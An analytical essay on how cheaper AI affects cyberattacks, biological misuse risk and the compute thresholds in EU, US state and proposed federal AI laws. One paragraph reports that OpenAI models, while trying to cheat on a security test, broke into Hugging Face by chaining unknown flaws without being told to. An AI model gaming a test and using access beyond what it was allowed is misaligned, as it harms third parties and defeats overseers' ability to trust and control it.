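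After a software flaw is found, somebody has to confirm the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it, and then users have to install it. AI can help write the fix faster, but a hospital, for example, still has to choose when to restart its machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That gap is large, though some of the reports are recent and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without anyone updating the ledger.

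Cheaper discovery can increase the backlog of unfixed flaws. If a volunteer project receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 40, it has 600 unfixed flaws after ten months. If the price of searching halves and the reports double, it has 1,600. The flaws already existed, but attackers with similar models can now find them too. Attackers can also get clues from published fixes, as in Epoch's Firefox test, and the danger lasts until users update.

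Britain's NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Large software companies can hire people to handle them, but a town's water system may have nobody to spare. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore proposes giving utilities free tools, money and technical help, and paying important nonprofits to find and fix flaws.

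David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. That seems right for organisations that update slowly. But the agency says that none of the weaknesses it has seen agents exploit are new, that current frameworks are easy to detect, and that good basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks. So the harm from cheap attacks depends heavily on how many organisations still neglect basic security.

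### Biological misuse

Cheap AI advice probably matters less in biology, where much of the difficulty is physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a trial of 153 novices, randomly assigned to do laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

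Written plans improved more in a 2025 trial by Anthropic, where people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. The two trials used different tasks and participants, but together they suggest that a model can improve a plan long before it gives a beginner the skill to carry it out.

RAND's hacking tests give reason not to rely on results from 2025 models. But the newer model in those tests could do the whole task itself, whereas a chatbot cannot handle equipment or obtain controlled materials. A novice's AI bill is also tiny compared with the cost of a laboratory, so cutting it 13-fold would change little. A newer model that gives better practical guidance could matter much more, and the 2025 trials cannot rule that out.

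### Rare disasters and better data

The evidence is strongest against a very large, early rise in everyday incidents. If the share of US adults facing such incidents had doubled from 10% to 20% between June and September, the polls would almost certainly have detected it. The polls provide little evidence about attacks on businesses whose customers never hear of them, and they don't cover the months after September.

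They also provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. Suppose cheaper AI had raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 10%. There would still be a 90% chance of no such attack in a given year, and a 59% chance of none in five years. A year without an attack is therefore very weak evidence that the risk has stayed low.

AI has already carried out a complex attack on real systems. Epoch AI notes that in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. They combined at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The case does not show that criminals could do the same.

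To isolate the effect of price, researchers would need to know which models attackers use and what they pay. Police could recover some of this from seized servers, and AI companies could publish it for accounts they close. *AI Hacking Incidents* identifies a model for only 119 of its 289 attacks. With better records, DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026 could serve as a natural experiment. If cost limits attackers, those paying DeepSeek should have moved to other models or made fewer attempts, while those running downloaded weights on their own machines should have carried on as before.

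Insurers could help by publishing monthly incidents per client, by client size. If cheap AI makes low-value targets worth attacking, incidents should rise fastest among the smallest firms. A rise concentrated among large firms would suggest that better models or new tools matter more than price.

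## What falling costs do to the thresholds written into law

Nobody has shown that cheaper AI causes more harm, but several governments have already chosen which developers to regulate, nearly all of them by setting a fixed threshold of training compute. As training gets cheaper, different models and companies exceed that threshold, without any change to the law.

### The thresholds now in force

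The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, law as of 27 July 2026). Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", which the European Commission (2025) describes as specific to the most advanced models. The model's developer has to assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer who contests the classification has to argue from what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

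The United States had a federal threshold for about fifteen months. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, share their safety-test results and report how they protected the weights. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed could finish a 10^26 run in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it at least showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting.

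California then put 10^26 into state law. SB 53, as archived by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model above that threshold. These developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. "Large" frontier developers, those whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law focuses on single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

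New York and Illinois have copied both of California's tests. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough. Amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it into line with California's law from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the first state requirement for outside audits of large frontier developers, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports.

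### The federal proposals

Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would place more duties on larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, puts the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by rule. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* explains that the total includes major updates as well as the original training.

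The bill also sets thresholds in dollars. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts a developer in the large tier if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. For the very large tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* counts spending whether a company expenses it at once or spreads it over several years, so a company could not lower its total by switching between the two.

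Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes two other proposals that would impose heavier duties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Heavier duties make an error in the threshold more serious, whether the threshold covers a harmless model or leaves out a dangerous one.

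| Law or bill | Training compute | Money test | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The Commission amends it "when necessary" |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | No longer applies |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for most duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly reports from 2028 |
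| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly reports from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Tiers by revenue and AI spending | Officials amend it by rule |

### How quickly a capability slips below the threshold

If better methods cut the training compute for a given capability threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in October 2023, when the US order came out, would take a twenty-seventh of that three years later. That is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

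The cost of a training run falls faster than the number of operations it needs, because each operation also gets cheaper. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, chips deliver 3.3 times as many operations per dollar after three years. A training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would then need 27 times fewer operations and cost $100 million / (27 × 3.3), or about $1.1 million.

The threefold rate comes from Epoch's review of 2025, and Epoch's newer estimate is about sixfold. The table also includes the older rate for image recognition.

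| Yearly fall in training compute | What took 10^26 FLOP in 2023, three years later | What cost $100 million in 2023, three years later | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (image recognition) | 6 × 10^24 | $1.9 million | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold (Epoch, 2025) | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.1 million | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold (Epoch, newer) | 4.6 × 10^23 | $140,000 | 1.3 years |

After three years, the results from the two Epoch rates differ by a factor of eight. If progress did speed up, with two years at the threefold rate and one at the sixfold rate, the result would be about 1.9 × 10^24. But the two estimates may differ because of their methods, in which case the faster rate might apply to the whole period. Both rates are also averages for general ability, and the compute needed to train a particular skill, such as writing exploits, could fall at a different rate. A newcomer who does not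 know the leading companies' methods will need more compute than any of these figures.

A model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has already beaten one above it. Meta put the training compute of its largest Llama 3 model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 beat that model with about a tenth as much compute, which puts it well below the threshold.

The price of using a model can drop without any fall in training compute, so Epoch's 13-fold annual fall should not be used in this calculation. Using it would give 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP after three years, a tenth of the lowest figure in the table. It would also count cheaper chips twice in the dollar calculation, because the price of use already reflects them.

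Thresholds set in dollars erode faster than those set in FLOP because better chips also lower the cost of computing power. Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of training compute for some capability in 2026, enough to meet the spending test for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Including chip improvements, the same capability would cost about $50 million in 2028 at the threefold rate and $12.5 million at the sixfold rate.

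### How developers rise above it

Old capabilities come to need less computing power than a fixed threshold, while more developers exceed the threshold as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. The cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run in 2024 would cost $70 million, which implies about $7 million for 10^25. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. The Commission's figure may include more than chip rental. After two years of improvement in chips, the lower estimate falls to about $3 million and a starting figure of €30 million falls to about €14 million, amounts that many startups can raise.

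Together, the two trends can make a threshold cover the wrong company. A firm that uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model has to comply with California's law, while a more skilful rival that trains a better one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP does not. The number of covered models may grow every year while a growing share of capable models falls below the threshold.

### Is 10^25 too low?

David Sacks has criticized the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. In October 2026 he wrote on X that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he said in late November that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, and that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

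The factor of 100 is probably about right for the largest models, but not for all the leading ones. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, so the gap between them and the proposed threshold is at most tenfold.

A rough calculation shows how capable a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be today. Compute for the largest runs grows fivefold a year and methods improve three- to sixfold, so the frontier advances as if compute were growing 15- to 30-fold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gap amounts to

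ln(100) / ln(15) ≈ 1.7 years, or ln(100) / ln(30) ≈ 1.4 years

A model that a skilled team trains with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 should therefore perform about as well as the best models of 16 to 20 months earlier. Reaching that performance with the methods of October 2023 would have taken between 2.7 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the threshold in that year's US order.

Defenders of a low threshold can reply that a capability that was dangerous in 2024 is no safer now just because leading developers have built stronger models. If a model could help someone plan a biological attack then, an equally good model can do so today. This is right unless society has adapted since, for example by patching the software flaws that the older model could exploit.

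But the risk a new model adds depends on what people can already download. The best open-weight models of 2026 were mostly two to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a startup's new model is 16 to 20 months behind, it gives attackers little they can't already get, and regulating it would add little safety. Sacks's objection is therefore fairly strong for ordinary models just above 10^25 FLOP.

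It is weaker for unusually efficient models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5 with an estimated eleventh of the compute. A threshold set at a tenth of frontier compute has some chance of including such a model, which a threshold at the frontier would miss. This seems a better argument for a 10^25 threshold than the fact that old dangers persist, because a new capability is most likely to escape its first developers' control through near-frontier open-weight models.

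The effect on startups depends on what duties the threshold triggers. Telling a regulator about a model and running some tests would be a modest burden on a company that has just spent several million dollars on training, but annual audits or approval before release would be a substantial one. A revenue test like California's would spare most startups the heavier duties even if the compute threshold were 10^25. Even Kumar and Manning's upper forecast was only 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and most software companies use other firms' models instead of training their own, so "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for the next few years.

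### Computing that happens after training

None of these thresholds counts the computing a model uses once its training is finished. If the roughly $100,000 in usage costs for the attack on HAWK all paid for output at $25 per million tokens, Mythos Preview produced 4 billion tokens. If it also used 500 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, the whole project took

4 × 10^9 × 2 × 5 × 10^11 = 4 × 10^21 FLOP

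or one part in 25,000 of a 10^26 training run. Both assumptions could be several times too high or too low without changing the point, which is that an amount of computing far too small to register on a training threshold can produce a serious attack.

Using more compute at inference can also make up for a smaller training run. It raised o1's mathematics score from about 20% to about 80% without changing the model's training compute, so every law in the table would treat the model the same at both scores.

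The price of using a model can affect how well a threshold based on training compute works. As answers of a given quality get cheaper, someone with a fixed budget can buy more attempts from a model below the threshold. On tasks where more attempts help and a program can identify a successful one, the best result available from models below the threshold improves even if nobody trains a new model.

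Legislators would find this gap hard to close, because their laws apply to developers and not to users. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't specify how much inference they should allow during tests, and it requires no assessment for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Distilled models

Distillation leaves an even larger share of the computing uncounted. Suppose a company has a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 500 billion parameters for each token. The company uses it to generate a trillion tokens of training data, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. It then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including that trillion, which takes another 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

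On a plain reading, the state laws count only the 9 × 10^23 operations, because they list the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The EU would count more, because Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes computing used to generate synthetic data. That would bring the total to 1.9 × 10^24. Both totals are far below any of the thresholds, and neither includes the 2 × 10^26 used to train the larger model. A regulator might argue that training a large model in order to distil it also counts, since the recital refers broadly to activities meant to improve a model before deployment. That argument would hardly work against a developer who bought the larger model's answers from another company.

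Technology's Legal Edge explains that, under European law, smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose models if the larger one did. They have the lighter duties that apply to all such models, but this status alone does not put them in the systemic-risk class.

A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes two ways a model could count as a frontier model under New York's original law. It could be trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both the dollar test and the distillation clause.

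Removing the dollar test made the law more durable. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, $100 million already bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and two more years of cheaper chips would raise that to about 3.2 × 10^26. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would therefore cost less than $100 million, so the amended law would cover it but the original would not. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would cover models that pass either test, more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million, so a model above 10^26 operations would stay covered however cheap chips became.

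The distillation clause covered small, cheap models made by large companies. Under the amended law, which lacks the clause, a large company that distils its best model into one below 10^26 operations has no duty to publish a transparency report on the small model, even if far more people use it. The clause had limits, though. It applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so a small team copying a rival's model was exempt anyway. Its $5 million minimum would also quickly have exempted more distillation as chips and methods improved. Distillation that cost $5 million in late 2025 would cost between about $560,000 and $1.1 million a year later.

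### Fine-tuned models

All three state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold. This matters because some recent models, such as GLM-5.3, gained all their new ability after pre-training. Counting this later training also makes it harder for developers to foresee when they will cross the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to recitals in the EU's act under which developers should know before they finish training that they will cross its threshold, since training takes a lot of planning. That is reasonable for one large run but less so for a base model that a company keeps improving for a year, which may cross the threshold with its fourth or fifth upgrade.

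The California text is less strict about people who modify somebody else's model. A model's total includes its original training, so a fine-tuned copy of a 10^26 model can be a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train it. Someone who downloads the weights and spends a few hundred dollars on removing the safeguards doesn't meet that definition, and so apparently has no duties under SB 53. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same wording, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the developer in a similar way. Legislators probably wanted to protect hobbyists and small companies, but the result is that only the original developer has duties. The law does cover that developer's decision to publish the model, because making a model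 available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it.

The state laws do not cover specialised models, whatever their size. A frontier model must be a foundation model, trained on broad data and designed for general use, which excludes protein-design tools. The laws have no equivalent of the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models.

### Whether reviews can keep up

A threshold reviewed every year would be three to six times too high for a fixed capability by the next review. That error is tolerable for a rough filter. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold ten times lower to allow for later improvements. This margin would last 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Yearly reviews are therefore frequent enough if each one promptly leads to a change.

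California may not update its thresholds fast enough. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature then has to pass a bill to change them. SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to its enactment on 29 September. In that much time, the compute needed for a given capability falls another 2.2- to 3.7-fold. A legislature that acted on every report could still stay within a tenfold margin, but legislatures are unlikely to reopen the same law every year, with companies lobbying over each change.

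The other states will start later and require less. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029, and each must include recommended updates only if there are any. The Illinois report will come more than five years after the order that introduced the 10^26 threshold. By then, a capability that needed that much compute in 2023 would need about 300 times less at the threefold rate and about 11,000 times less at the sixfold rate. Extrapolating over so long a period is unreliable, but even the lower figure would make the original threshold irrelevant to that capability.

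Officials can act faster than legislatures. The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. The article sets no date, and the threshold was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026. Ansari criticises the lack of any formula for adjusting it. The FRONTIER Act would give American officials a similar power. But a government that dislikes the law could use such a power to raise the threshold until the law covered nobody.

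A formula could lower the threshold automatically, but officials would still need to test smaller models to choose between a threefold and a sixfold rate.

The other remedies in these laws help only partly. Designation can cover an efficient or distilled model, but only the EU's law provides for it. The states' revenue test covers no additional models and uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in February therefore does not become a large frontier developer until the following January, by which time the leading models may have advanced a good deal.

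### Up or down

The laws mostly push reviewers to raise the thresholds. California's department must keep the definition on models "at the frontier", and the European Commission says it may update its own threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the Commission's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Yet Article 51 lists better algorithms as a reason for changing the threshold, and if the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. SB 53 has the same tension, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage, which do not depend on how far ahead the leaders are.

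The law partly addresses the spread of capabilities. It does not count the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. So a company cannot excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that an open-weight model gives the same help. This rule is sensible when capabilities spread, but it applies only to models above 10^26.

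Raising California's threshold fivefold a year from September 2025, to keep pace with the largest training runs, would bring it to about 7.6 × 10^26 operations by January 2027. That would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest training runs and the best models have become less closely connected, so a threshold based on the largest runs can miss the best models.

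California's two tests make it easier to lower the threshold than the dispute over 10^25 suggests. If the state lowered it to 10^25 and kept the revenue test, companies with over $500 million in revenue would have to assess and report on many more of their models, including some distilled ones. Startups with models above the new threshold would have to publish basic facts about them and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make. A lower threshold would stop large companies from leaving the law's scope simply by training more efficiently, though it would not cover a small team's distilled model or a long run of inference.
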